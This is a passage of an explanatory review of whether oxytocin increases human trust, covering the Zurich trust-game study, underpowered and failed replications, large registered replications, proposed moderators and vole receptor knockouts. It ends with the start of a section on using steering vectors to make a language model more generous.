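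The same laboratory had also reported one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. In its "envelope task", participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope, and the researchers measured trust by how far participants left it open. Oxytocin increased trust by about two standard deviations, four times the effect in Zurich. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated the task with 95 people and then with 61. Both times the oxytocin group was less trusting than the placebo group, by 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

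The effect may have failed to replicate partly because the experimenters knew who had taken oxytocin in the first experiment but not in the repeats. Experimenters who know this can influence participants without meaning to. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but it is suspicious that a very large effect disappeared once the experimenters no longer knew.

### Blood levels and receptor genes

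A more basic problem with the blood evidence was that researchers could not be sure they were measuring oxytocin accurately. Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, checked the two most widely used commercial tests by adding a known amount of oxytocin to human plasma, the liquid part of blood. They got repeatable readings only after extraction, which separates the hormone from other substances in the plasma.

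Christensen and colleagues then took twelve blood samples from each of 82 people over about six hours, while the participants played a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They found no significant relationship between the players' oxytocin and their trust.

In a much larger study, *U-Shaped Relation between Plasma Oxytocin Levels and Behavior in the Trust Game*, Zhong, Monakhov and colleagues (2012) measured oxytocin in 1,158 people and found that those with low or high levels were more trusting than those in between. If oxytocin simply made people trusting, trust should have risen steadily with the hormone. The spray experiments had not led anyone to expect a U-shape, though one could invent an explanation for it afterwards.

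These studies don't directly contradict the blood tests in Los Angeles described earlier. Zak and colleagues measured oxytocin just after someone had shown trust in the participant, whereas Zhong and colleagues measured people's baseline levels. But Nave and colleagues' objection to how researchers measure oxytocin in blood applies to all of this research.

Researchers also tested whether people with certain variants of the oxytocin receptor gene were more trusting. According to Nave and colleagues, recent studies with large samples had found no consistent association between any variant and trust. Because the gene has many variants and trust can be measured in many ways, small studies can easily find a chance association that larger ones do not replicate.

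### How much of the spray reaches the brain?

In 2016, Lane and colleagues added two doubts to the one about whether a nasal dose reaches the brain in time for the game. Brain tissue breaks oxytocin down quickly, so the usual doses of 24 to 40 international units may not deliver enough to change behaviour. The usual dose may also be the wrong one, because in one experiment 8 units affected how people recognised emotions and 24 units did not.

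Lane and colleagues still thought it likely that nasal oxytocin affects the brain somehow. Besides the measurements in cerebrospinal fluid, they cited research in which it altered activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, in monkeys much as it does in humans. But they did not think anyone had established the dose or the timing.

Poor delivery would explain why the replications failed, but it doesn't make the original result more credible. The men in Zurich took oxytocin by the same route as the men in later experiments, at a similar dose and with a similar wait. If too little reached the later participants' brains, too little probably reached the first ones' too, and the difference found in Zurich would need another explanation. Because of the delivery problem, the failed replications are evidence about the spray and don't show what oxytocin does when the brain releases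 it naturally.

### What an experiment with 58 investors can detect

The simplest explanation for the failed replications is that the original experiment was too small. Investors on oxytocin sent 1.5 units more than those on placebo, and transfers within each group had a standard deviation of about 3, so the standardised effect was 0.51.

If the true standardised effect were 0.51, an experiment with 29 people per group would produce a test statistic of about 0.51 × √(29/2), or 1.94, on average. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires about 2.00. Chance moves the statistic up or down by about 1 from one experiment to the next, so the experiment's power, its probability of reaching 2.00, would be slightly below 50%. If the true effect were 0.2, the average statistic would be only 0.76 and the power about 12%.

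The one-sided test that Kosfeld and colleagues used has a lower threshold than a two-sided test, so a result in the predicted direction is more likely to pass it. The table shows the odds of passing each test and the average size of the effects that would pass the one-sided test.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Chance of a significant result, two-sided | Chance of a significant result, one-sided | Average estimate among significant one-sided results |
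|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | about 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 19% | about 0.58 |
| 0.51 | 48% | 61% | about 0.68 |

The last column shows how much significant results from experiments of this size exaggerate the true effect. When the true effect is 0.2, significant results average nearly three times that. Even when the hormone does nothing, the few results that reach significance by chance show an effect of about half a standard deviation. So we would expect a published result to be about as large as Zurich's 0.51 whether the true effect was moderate, small or zero.

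For the same reason, we can't treat the "even chance" as a fact about oxytocin. It assumes that the true effect equals the observed one, and under that assumption any result right at the significance threshold implies about 50% power.

Low power also makes the early failures weaker evidence against an effect. Even if the true effect were 0.51, each of the four follow-ups that compared separate groups would have had at most a 50% chance of detecting it on a two-sided test. A run of failures is some evidence against an effect that large, but it could easily happen if oxytocin had a smaller effect.

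The problem extended to the whole field. Lane and colleagues report a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Walum and colleagues (2016), which found that the average study of nasal oxytocin in healthy people had a statistical power of 16%. Walum and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of the statistically significant findings in the literature were false. *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* (Quintana, 2020) later examined 107 studies from 35 meta-analyses and found an average power of 12.2%, with no noticeable improvement over eight years.

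The 80% figure depends on how many of the ideas researchers test are true. If they test 1,400 ideas, of which 100 are true, then with 16% power they will detect 16 of the true ones, and at the 5% threshold 65 of the 1,300 false ones will also look significant. So 65 of the 81 significant findings, or 80%, will be false. If half of the ideas were true, the same calculation would give 24%. Walum and colleagues' estimate is therefore reasonable only if most hypotheses about the spray were unlikely to be true. The failed replications suggest that many were, but the estimate is not a count of findings shown to be false.

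### One laboratory opens its file drawer

Small studies are most misleading when only the successful ones are published. Researchers call the unpublished studies the "file drawer". People outside a laboratory usually don't know what is in its file drawer, but Lane and colleagues published theirs in 2016.

Between 2009 and 2014, the researchers ran eight studies on 453 people, using 25 tasks to measure 13 outcomes, including trust, empathy, compassion, guilt, jealousy, sleep and pain. Oxytocin had a significant overall effect in only one task, the original envelope task. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 25 tasks. When the researchers combined the cognitive, emotional and behavioural results, the average effect was 0.003 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.10. For trust alone, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.22 to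 0.30.

Readers of the journals would have got a different impression, because only one of the five articles the laboratory had published from this work reported a null result. The researchers had tried to publish other null results, but journals rejected their paper on conformity once, and their papers on compassion and on whether people want what others want twice each. One journal also rejected the failed replication of the envelope task before another accepted it. Lane and colleagues wrote that these years had turned them from "believers" into "skeptics".

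They also found interactions in five of the 25 tasks, where oxytocin seemed to work only for some people or in some conditions. They gave these interactions little weight, noting that such moderators rarely reappear in the next study and that researchers usually think of them after seeing the data, as they had in some of their own published work.

Their estimate of how many studies went unpublished is less convincing. They published five articles from 13 outcomes, a rate of 38.5%, and applied that rate to 626 articles in a database to conclude that about 1,000 studies might be unpublished. This assumes that their laboratory is typical, treats articles and outcomes as equivalent, and relies on a search for "oxytocin" and "human" that would also find articles about other subjects. Their own unpublished results are good evidence that selective publication happened, but results from one laboratory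 can't show how common it was.

An average of zero across trust, guilt and jealousy could also hide a real effect on one of them. Researchers had to repeat the trust game with many more people to settle the question about trust.

### The registered replication of 2020

Fehr was among those who did so. Declerck, Boone and colleagues published the result in 2020 as a registered report, *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*. They recruited 677 men, 307 in Antwerp and 370 in Magdeburg, and gave about half of them 24 units of oxytocin and the rest a saline spray.

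Declerck and colleagues thought earlier replications had failed because they left out a step from the Zurich experiment, in which the men spent five minutes at shared tables before the game. If oxytocin strengthens people's response to friendly social signals, it might have little effect when everyone sits alone in a cubicle. The team therefore assigned 326 men to a condition with brief social contact and 351 to one without, and predicted that oxytocin would have a larger effect with contact.

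The researchers tried several forms of contact between participants before choosing one. In 11 pilot sessions with 14 to 16 people each, they first had participants introduce themselves, mention a hobby and shake hands. Average transfers ranged from 8.9 to 10.9 units out of 12, which left little room for oxytocin to raise them. The researchers then had men wait together for five minutes without introductions, but nobody spoke, the situation became awkward, and the average fell to 7.5. In the version they chose, eight men sat at a table for eight minutes, filled in questionnaires and were free to talk. Average transfers were about 8.

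The prediction failed. The table compares the results with the original results, using the coefficients that Declerck and colleagues published. Their analysis also accounted for each man's general trust in others and attitude to risk. The interval for the contact condition is approximated from those coefficients.

| Experiment | Investors | Extra units sent with oxytocin | 95% confidence interval |
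|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005 | 58 | 1.5 | about 0 to 3 |
| Declerck and colleagues, with contact | 326 | −0.1 | about −1.0 to 0.7 |
| Declerck and colleagues, without contact | 351 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

With contact, the condition closer to the original, men on oxytocin sent very slightly less than men on placebo. Without contact, they sent half a unit more, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.20). Neither interval includes the 1.5 units from the original Zurich study, so an effect that large is very unlikely among men like these.

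Declerck and colleagues had enough participants to support this conclusion. They needed 83 men per group for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect with a one-sided test. They also applied a stricter standard, "small telescopes", which tests whether a replication could detect an effect so small that the original study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it. For the Zurich experiment that effect is 0.32 standard deviations, and a replication needs 122 men per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Declerck and colleagues had about 160 men per group in the contact condition and slightly more in the other.

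They also compared how well different statistical models predicted the data. A model in which neither oxytocin nor contact mattered did 10 to 20 times better than one with an overall effect of oxytocin, and 75 to 292 times better than one that also let the effect of oxytocin depend on contact. These ratios depended on how large an effect the researchers assumed beforehand, but the simplest model did best under every assumption they tried.

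Problems with the spraying don't seem to explain the failure to replicate. Declerck and colleagues gave the men detailed instructions on how to use the spray, including the angle of the bottle. When they left out men with past nose surgery or serious nasal obstruction, 564 remained and the result was much the same. Men who felt more discomfort from the spray sent less if they had taken oxytocin, but leaving out everyone with more than negligible discomfort did not produce a significant effect either. It also didn't matter whether the men believed they had taken a hormone.

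A defender of the 2005 result could still object that the contact differed between the two studies. In Zurich, the researchers told the men that they would not play against anyone from their own table. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, an online account of the replication, Declerck, Boone, Vogt, Pauwels and Fehr explain that they instead told the men their partner was one of the seven people they had just met. The contact may also have backfired, since they found that men who had sat together reported feeling less connected to the others than men who had never met.

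The contact condition did turn out to be less friendly than the researchers had planned. But an effect that disappears when contact is slightly awkward is much narrower than "oxytocin increases trust in humans". Declerck and her co-authors accept this, writing that the answer to the general question of whether oxytocin increases trust is "no" if it has to cover all people in all situations. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review of the wider literature, quotes their conclusion that the simple hypothesis "can no longer be endorsed". They did notice a possible effect in distrustful men in the no-contact condition, but they had not predicted it.

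### The pooled test of 2026

A second team, Kroll and six colleagues, had no part in the original work. They repeated the experiment in Maastricht with 211 participants, using the dose from Zurich and a similar period of social contact. They published the study in 2026, also as a registered report. Romain Espinosa handled it for Peer Community In Registered Reports, which reviews research plans independently of any one journal.

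Kroll and colleagues wanted to know whether oxytocin had an effect large enough to be worth studying, so they planned an equivalence test as well as the usual one. In a reply to reviewers, Kroll (2023, *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*) set the bounds at 0.33 standard deviations in either direction, or about one unit in the trust game. One reviewer thought these bounds too wide, because the typical effect in meta-analyses of oxytocin is only 0.14. Kroll answered that the team did not aim to show that oxytocin has no effect at all. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 2,500 participants, and most laboratories test only 20 to 50 people per group, so they could not detect an effect below 0.33 anyway.

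The experiment found no evidence that oxytocin increased trust, but it could not settle the question on its own because the equivalence test was inconclusive. By a rough calculation, with 211 people the test's 90% confidence interval extends about 0.23 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. The interval fits inside the equivalence bounds of ±0.33 only if the estimate is within 0.10 of zero, so even a small chance fluctuation could make the test inconclusive.

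Kroll and colleagues therefore combined their data with data from 321 men in the 2020 replication, as they had planned from the start. This brought the total to 532 participants and narrowed the interval to about 0.14 on each side. They again found no increase in trust, and this time the equivalence test indicated that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories.

The 321 men almost certainly came from the contact condition, which had 326, with a few left out. That was a natural choice because Kroll and colleagues had also used social contact. But the pooled result excludes the men who had no contact, who sent slightly more on oxytocin, so it is best read as a result about men who have briefly met. Including the men without contact would probably not have revived the original claim, because their extra half unit is only about 0.13 standard deviations, and even the top of its confidence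 interval is below the effect in Zurich.

During the review, Espinosa also objected that people who talk together may influence one another's decisions, so a group of eight may provide less information than eight separate people. Kroll replied that the participants had not yet heard about the trust game when they met, and offered an extra analysis if Espinosa felt strongly about it. If the meetings did make the decisions more alike, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than calculated above.

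### Were the null results just insensitive?

People who still think oxytocin affects social behaviour can argue, with some justification, that most of the negative studies were too small to show anything. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* reanalysed results from a meta-analysis of 43 studies and found that 26.1% of the non-significant effects were measured too imprecisely to tell whether an effect was present or absent. It also examined 34 non-significant results that one laboratory had not previously published, and 73.5% of those were too imprecise. So if researchers publish more of their unpublished studies, most of those studies may also be unable to show whether oxytocin has an effect.

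The answer also depends on how small an effect one cares about. Quintana set the smallest effect of interest at 0.1 standard deviations and found that none of 26 non-significant meta-analyses could rule out an effect of that size. By this standard, the field has almost no true null results and almost no reliable positive ones.

A randomised, double-blind experiment reported in 2019 produced more informative negative results. It tested oxytocin and vasopressin on a series of social tasks, and neither hormone had an overall effect on any of them. Depending on the method of analysis, between 47% and 83% of the results were sensitive enough to count as evidence that there was no such effect.

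For trust itself, the objection applies to the small follow-ups before 2015 but much less to the two large replications. Declerck and colleagues could have detected an effect much smaller than the one in Zurich, and the pooled data were precise enough to pass an equivalence test. These results still can't rule out a very small effect. According to *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research*, an experiment with an ordinary two-sided test needs 394 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Neither replication had groups that large. In the trust game, an effect of that size would be a little over half a unit out of 12.

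If such an effect exists, the Zurich experiment's estimate was at least twice its true size. If it doesn't, the original difference was due to chance or to some unidentified feature of the experiment. The present data can't show which of these explanations is right. They also describe averages, and the average effect could be close to zero even if oxytocin makes a minority of men more trusting and doesn't affect the rest.

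## Does oxytocin change trust in some people and settings?

Researchers who still think oxytocin spray works mostly argue that it makes some people more trusting and others less, which would explain why the average effect is near zero. *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition*, a 2025 systematic review, concludes that the effects seem to depend strongly on the individual and the context.

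The view that oxytocin's effects depend on the person and the setting became the leading account years before the large replications failed. In 2011, the psychologist Jennifer Bartz and three colleagues published a review, *Social effects of oxytocin in humans: context and person matter*. More than 40% of the results they examined showed no overall effect of the spray, and about 60% showed an effect that depended on the situation or the participant. They argued that researchers should ask when and for whom oxytocin makes people prosocial, rather than whether it does.

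We would expect the many missing main effects and many interactions in these figures if context matters, but also if oxytocin does nothing and researchers keep searching for subgroups.

### Context and person

Bartz and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism. Oxytocin might reduce anxiety, strengthen the desire for closeness or draw attention to social cues. In each case, its effect should depend on what the person is already like. Someone who finds closeness reassuring might become warmer, while someone who expects rejection might become more guarded.

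One of their own experiments fits this idea. In 2010 they gave 31 men oxytocin on one occasion and placebo on another, and asked the men how caring their mothers had been when they were children. After oxytocin, men who felt secure in their relationships remembered their mothers as more caring, and anxious men remembered them as less caring. *Oxytocin amplifies negative childhood memories for anxiously attached adults* (Petrova, 2026) reports part of the same pattern, with the hormone strengthening bad childhood memories in people who are anxious about relationships. Few findings that oxytocin's effects depend on the person or setting have even this much support, but this one is about memory, not trust.

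The evidence on trust is much thinner. Bartz and colleagues also tested 14 people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves an intense fear of abandonment, and 13 people without it. The participants played a game in which both players do best if both cooperate. Oxytocin seemed to make the people with the disorder less trusting and less cooperative. But each group was split between oxytocin and placebo, leaving only about seven people per condition. Ebert and colleagues found no effect of oxytocin in a trust game that also included people with the disorder.

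Autistic traits are another proposed moderator. In *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021) suggested that the link between oxytocin and trust is hard to find because people differ widely in their sensitivity to the hormone. They found the link in people without autistic traits. In an earlier study of 27 men, Bartz and colleagues found that oxytocin improved the ability to judge other people's feelings only in those with more autistic traits. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they lead to opposite predictions about who should respond to oxytocin. In the 2020 replication with 677 men, Declerck and colleagues found no sign that autistic traits changed the effect of oxytocin on trust (P = 0.42).

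### Attention to social cues

In 2016, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and Ahmad Abu-Akel developed one of these possible mechanisms into a separate theory, the social salience hypothesis. They proposed that oxytocin works with the brain's dopamine system to make social cues stand out. If so, oxytocin should make people friendlier in friendly settings and more hostile or wary in competitive ones, and it should have little effect where there are hardly any social cues.

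Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues had already published the best-known evidence for this in 2009. They had 56 people play a game of chance against a fictitious opponent. When the opponent won more money, people reported more envy after oxytocin than after placebo. When the opponent won less, they reported more gloating. Oxytocin made no difference when the outcomes were equal, and it did not change general mood, so it was not simply intensifying every feeling. If the finding is right, oxytocin can strengthen some of the least prosocial emotions.

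Nina Marsh, Vanessa Jeske and colleagues in Germany recently used a similar idea to explain the result described in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026). They gave 54 healthy young men 60 euros each and showed them 60 short profiles of strangers, 40 of whom were in need. The men could give each stranger up to one euro and keep the rest.

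| Childhood adversity | Average donation, placebo | Average donation, oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | €8.22 | €15.68 |
| Lower | €20.01 | €9.46 |

Oxytocin nearly doubled donations among men with hard childhoods and halved them among the other men. If the groups were of equal size, the overall averages would be about 14.1 euros with placebo and 12.6 with oxytocin, so a researcher who ignored childhood adversity would have seen almost no effect. The proposed explanation is that men with hard childhoods pay too little attention to others' needs and oxytocin raises that attention to a useful level, whereas it makes the other men oversensitive or hesitant.

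This is the kind of result defenders of context dependence have in mind, but the 54 men were split among four combinations, so each average comes from only about 13 of them. The explanation also assumes an ideal amount of oxytocin activity, with worse results above or below it. *Dose-response effects of exogenous oxytocin on social cognition* notes that much of the support for this assumption comes from studies that never compared doses directly.

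The salience hypothesis has had one much larger test. Declerck and colleagues used it to predict that oxytocin would increase trust more among men who had just met. When that prediction failed, they suggested in their online account, *Oxytocin and Trust*, that the meeting had produced negative cues. They may be right, but they classified the cues as negative only after seeing the data. If cues can be classified after the fact, the hypothesis can explain an increase, a decrease or no change equally well.

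### Favouring one's own group

The psychologist Carsten De Dreu proposed that oxytocin promotes care for one's own group and defence against rivals. In an experiment published in 2010, De Dreu and colleagues put 49 men into groups of three and gave each man 10 euros. For every euro a man paid into a shared pool, each member of his group, including himself, received 50 cents, so the group received 1.50 euros in total and he lost 50 cents. He could also pay into a second pool, which gave his group the same benefit but took 50 cents from every member of a rival group.

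Men given oxytocin paid more into a pool that only helped their own group, but not into one that also hurt a rival group. Further experiments suggested that they would act against another group mainly when it threatened their own. On this theory, oxytocin should increase our trust in members of our own group, but leave our trust in outsiders unchanged or even reduce it.

An experiment that De Dreu and other colleagues reported in 2019 complicated this. In it, 480 men, a large sample for the field, played a contest between attacking and defending groups. Attackers on oxytocin spent less on attacking but earned more, because they coordinated better and timed their attacks for when the other side was weakly defended. Oxytocin therefore affected attack, which the 2010 results had seemed to rule out, so the experiment changed the theory more than it confirmed it.

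The prediction about trust has some support. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder*, a 2024 review, cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust within groups but had no effect on trust in outsiders. The meta-analysis was published in 2012, so it included the small early studies but none of the large replications. The replications also fit the theory poorly. Students who have just sat around a table together should be closer to an in-group than men who have never met, but sitting together did not make oxytocin increase trust.

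Some newer evidence about groups is fragile. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* (2022) reports effects on suppressed anger and on how participants saw their partner, with P-values of 0.048 and 0.049. The researchers acknowledge that none of the significant results survived a correction for the number of tests. They argue that in early research, missing a real effect may be worse than reporting a false one. That is a reasonable argument for publishing such results, but they still need to be replicated before they can be believed.

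### Why moderators are so easy to find

If oxytocin has no effect on anyone, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. The chance that 20 independent tests all avoid one is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

Testing five personality traits in two settings with two measures of trust already takes 20 tests. Requiring P < 0.0025 in each test brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%, but it makes real effects much harder to detect. Tests on the same people are usually correlated, which changes the exact risk but doesn't remove the problem.

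The 2020 replication by Declerck and colleagues was careful, but its supplement contains 17 different tests of whether oxytocin's effect depended on something or appeared in a particular subgroup. These tests covered contact, blocked noses, nasal surgery, discomfort from the spray, autistic traits, sociability, trust, attitude to risk and selfishness. With 17 independent tests, we would expect about one false positive.

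Four results were significant. Oxytocin worked less well in men who found the spray uncomfortable. In men who disliked risk, contact significantly lowered oxytocin's effect. The other two results concerned men with a low disposition to trust, the only group anyone has followed up. Without contact, oxytocin raised their transfers by 1.3 units from an average of 7.0 (P = 0.039). With contact, the effect was 2.0 units lower (P = 0.029), so oxytocin was associated with a fall of about 0.7 units. Four significant results are more than chance would usually produce, but the tests were not independent. For instance, both results for distrustful men use the same data from men without contact.

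Declerck and colleagues called these analyses exploratory, but they went slightly beyond their data. They added made-up participants with average values to calculate how much clearer the pattern would become with 10% or 20% more men like those they had tested. This assumes that new data would confirm the pattern. However, they wrote that readers should treat the result with caution.

Mierop, Mikolajczak, Béna and colleagues (2020), in *How can intranasal oxytocin research be trusted?*, reviewed published findings that the effects of intranasal oxytocin in healthy people depend on the person or setting. The reported interactions varied enormously. Nobody had tried to replicate most of them, and the existing replication attempts were largely unsuccessful.

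Trust game studies also differ on whether oxytocin still helps after a partner has cheated. *Oxytocin Facilitates Social Learning by Promoting Conformity to Trusted Individuals* contrasts research in which the hormone stopped working after a betrayal with the Baumgartner experiment, in which men on oxytocin went on trusting. In another study, oxytocin made women, but not men, less forgiving after unfair treatment. Someone could build a theory that fits all these results, but it would have been hard to predict any of them from the others.

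Some factors that could plausibly change oxytocin's effects have also turned out not to matter. *Variation in DNA methylation of the oxytocin gene* (2026) examined chemical tags that can affect how active the gene is, and found that they did not change the spray's effect on trust or generosity. PsyPost's *A social bonding hormone boosts cooperation among men interacting with women* (2026) describes a study in which oxytocin increased men's cooperation with women whether or not the women were presented in a sexualised way.

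Context may still matter. Many drugs help only some patients, and a hormone need not affect everyone equally. But a moderator is convincing only if researchers name it in advance, predict the direction of its effect, and find the same effect in new people.

### The 2026 experiment on distrustful men

The best test so far meets those conditions. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues published *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* in August 2026. They preregistered the prediction from the 2020 data to answer the criticism that oxytocin researchers form their hypotheses after seeing the results.

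Researchers used a questionnaire to find 359 men with a low disposition to trust, and randomly gave them oxytocin or a placebo. The men then played the trust game anonymously. According to AlphaGalileo, investors had the same choices as in the Zurich experiment, but each unit was worth one euro. The medical news service epocrates reports that the men played a single round for real money. So an investor who sent everything risked 12 euros, compared with 4.80 francs a round in Zurich.

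Men on oxytocin sent about 15% more than men on placebo. Adjusting for personality traits made little difference. When the researchers added 219 low-trusting men from an earlier sample, making 578 in all, the increase was 16.9% and statistically significant.

The 15% increase among new participants is much better evidence than the pooled increase of 16.9%. To produce the pooled figure, the earlier men must have shown an increase of roughly 20%. That is close to the 19% among distrustful men without contact in 2020, and the earlier sample probably came from that experiment. If so, the pooled figure, unlike the 15%, includes the data that first suggested the hypothesis, and such data tend to exaggerate the effect.

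If distrustful men on placebo again sent about 7 units, a 15% increase would be roughly one unit. Judging by the confidence intervals from 2020, transfers in this group have a standard deviation of about 4 units, so the standardised effect is about 0.26, half the size of the effect in Zurich. With 359 men, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.9 units, so the true effect could be barely noticeable or quite substantial.

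Vogt and colleagues found no stronger effect in the most distrustful men than in moderately distrustful men. This is somewhat at odds with the 2020 data, in which the estimated effect was steadily larger in less trusting participants. But Vogt and colleagues' sample included only people with low trust scores, and with such a narrow range it could easily have missed a gradual change. A working paper by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, stated that the effect "is uniform" across distrustful people. The published abstract uses the more cautious "may be uniform", and the title now refers to men.

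That change was necessary because the experiment included no women. The researchers chose men so that they could compare the results with earlier studies. Women might well respond differently to oxytocin, or play differently even without it. In one of the small pilot sessions for the 2020 replication, men sent 7 units on average and women sent 12, but in other sessions the men sent more. Declerck and colleagues left women out of that study to avoid this source of variation.

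The experiment also didn't test how oxytocin produces the effect. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* points out that the hormone acts on many tissues outside the brain and might affect appetite or libido, so a change in behavior in a trust experiment could be a by-product of another effect.

None of the three theories clearly predicted this result. If oxytocin works by making social cues stand out, its effect should be least likely under complete anonymity. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites evidence that oxytocin can increase mistrust when people lack social information. The theory that oxytocin's effects depend on the person and the context is compatible with the result, but Bartz and colleagues' small experiment had suggested that oxytocin makes some wary people less trusting rather than more.

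### Can Vogt and Kroll both be right?

In the same year, Kroll and colleagues reported that oxytocin did not increase trust overall, and that its effect did not depend on baseline trust or on sensitivity to reward or punishment. The two experiments differed in important ways, so their results may not directly contradict each other.

| | Vogt and colleagues | Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 359 men, all low in trust | 211 men with varying levels of trust |
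| Before the game | No contact | Brief social contact |
| Use of the trust questionnaire | To select the men | To test whether the effect varied |
| Possible transfers | 0, 4, 8 or 12 | 0, 4, 8 or 12 |
| Effect of oxytocin | About 15% more sent | No increase found |
| Influence of baseline trust | None within the low range | None found |

The most important difference is whether participants met beforehand. In the 2020 study, distrustful men sent more on oxytocin only if they had not met anyone first. Kroll and colleagues had everyone meet, as in the Zurich study, so they tested for the effect in the setting where the earlier data suggested it would disappear.

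Their experiment was also too small to detect a difference of this size. In a 2023 reply to reviewers, Kroll acknowledged that with 220 men, the team could reliably detect only large differences between trusting and distrustful people. Suppose oxytocin raises transfers by 0.26 standard deviations in the less trusting half of men and does nothing for the rest. With 211 men and the team's strict 2% significance threshold, we estimate that the chance of detecting that difference is only about 8%, so a null result was likely even if Vogt and colleagues are right.

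The averages are compatible too. If half of men respond by 0.26 standard deviations and the others don't respond, the average effect is 0.13. That is well within the range of ±0.33 that Kroll and colleagues defined as too small for most laboratories to pursue. Even the effect in distrustful men is within that range.

The selection of participants may also have affected the results. According to Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, Kroll and colleagues recruited men aged 18 to 32 and excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder or in treatment for mental health problems. These exclusions were sensible for safety, but they could have left few extremely distrustful men in the study.

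So both results can be correct, but only if the claim about oxytocin is quite narrow, namely that the spray adds about one unit out of 12 to the transfers of distrustful men who have had no contact with the other players. Even this narrow claim would not explain the 2005 result. Kroll pointed out in the reply to reviewers that if only half of the men respond, their response must be very large to produce the average effect seen in Zurich. It would have to be about one standard deviation, four times what Vogt and colleagues found. The men in Zurich had also spent time together before playing, although not with their own partners.

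The University of Zurich's announcement also called the effect "selective", but Vogt and colleagues tested no trusting men, so their experiment can't show that oxytocin affects distrustful men more than others. The direct comparison comes from the 2020 experiment, in which trusting men without contact sent slightly less on oxytocin than on placebo. On the published figures, the difference between trusting and distrustful men was significant (P of about 0.04), but this was one of the exploratory results. Trusting men on placebo were also already sending 9.7 units out of 12, so they had less room to send more.

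A proper test of whether oxytocin affects trust only in some men would need to include both trusting and distrustful men in the same experiment, without social contact. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, researchers would need about 460 men in each of four groups, or some 1,850 in total. An easier first step would be to combine the raw data from existing experiments, which *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research* recommends as a more powerful way to study moderators. The 2020 replication and the two experiments from 2026 together include 1,247 men, though many of them had social contact.

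Independent replication would also help. Three of the four researchers behind the 2026 result also worked on the 2020 replication that suggested it, and no other team has yet repeated the experiment under full anonymity. For now, the evidence for a small effect in distrustful men is good but not conclusive.

### Voles that bond without the receptor

The animal research that inspired the trust experiments has also become more complicated. Much of it concerned prairie voles, which form long-term pairs. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (2024) describes bonded partners as preferring each other's company, behaving aggressively towards strangers, mating mainly with each other and showing distress when separated. To test for a bond, researchers usually place a vole between its partner and a stranger and measure how long it spends with each.

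For decades, drug experiments suggested that prairie voles needed oxytocin to form a preference for a partner. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, infusions of the hormone produced this preference in females, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented it.

Berendzen and colleagues then used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to breed voles without a working oxytocin receptor, and published the results in 2023. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a 2022 review from the same research group, describes the test. After living with a partner of the opposite sex for a week, both male and female altered voles still preferred that partner to a stranger. Mothers without the receptor could also nurse, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning.

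One explanation for the conflict with the drug experiments is that the altered voles had lacked the receptor since conception, so other systems could take over its role as their brains developed. An adult whose receptors are suddenly blocked does not have time to adapt this way. Another is that the drugs affected other receptors, such as those for vasopressin, which also contributes to bonding.

Later work from the laboratory that bred the voles without the oxytocin receptor found that they still preferred their partners but were less likely to reject new potential mates. In 2025, Annaliese Beery and colleagues at Berkeley reported on friendships between voles of the same sex. Ordinary voles came to prefer a companion within about a day, while voles without the receptor needed up to a week. The altered voles also lost track of their companions more easily when several animals shared a larger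 space. Oxytocin seems to help voles form attachments faster and to make those attachments more exclusive, but voles can become attached without it.

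## Can a steering vector make a language model more trusting or generous?

Nobody knows how much of a nasal dose of oxytocin reaches the brain. Researchers who steer a language model don't have this problem, because they set the numbers inside the network themselves. They can also run the same prompt with and without the change, so if the answer differs, the change caused it. In two small models, steering has had large effects on how much money they give away or invest with a stranger. It is much less clear that these effects amount to generosity or trust.

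### How to build a steering vector

To build a vector for generosity, researchers might write some prompts telling the model that it is a generous decision maker and others telling it that it is a selfish one. They average the activations that each kind of prompt produces at a chosen layer, then subtract the selfish average from the generous one to get the steering vector, *v*. The subtraction should roughly cancel out whatever the prompts have in common, such as the language and the rules of the game.

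To steer the model, the researchers give it a neutral prompt and replace the activations *h* at that layer with

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

The size of α sets how strongly the vector steers the model. A positive α pushes the model towards generosity, a negative α towards selfishness, and an α of zero has no effect.

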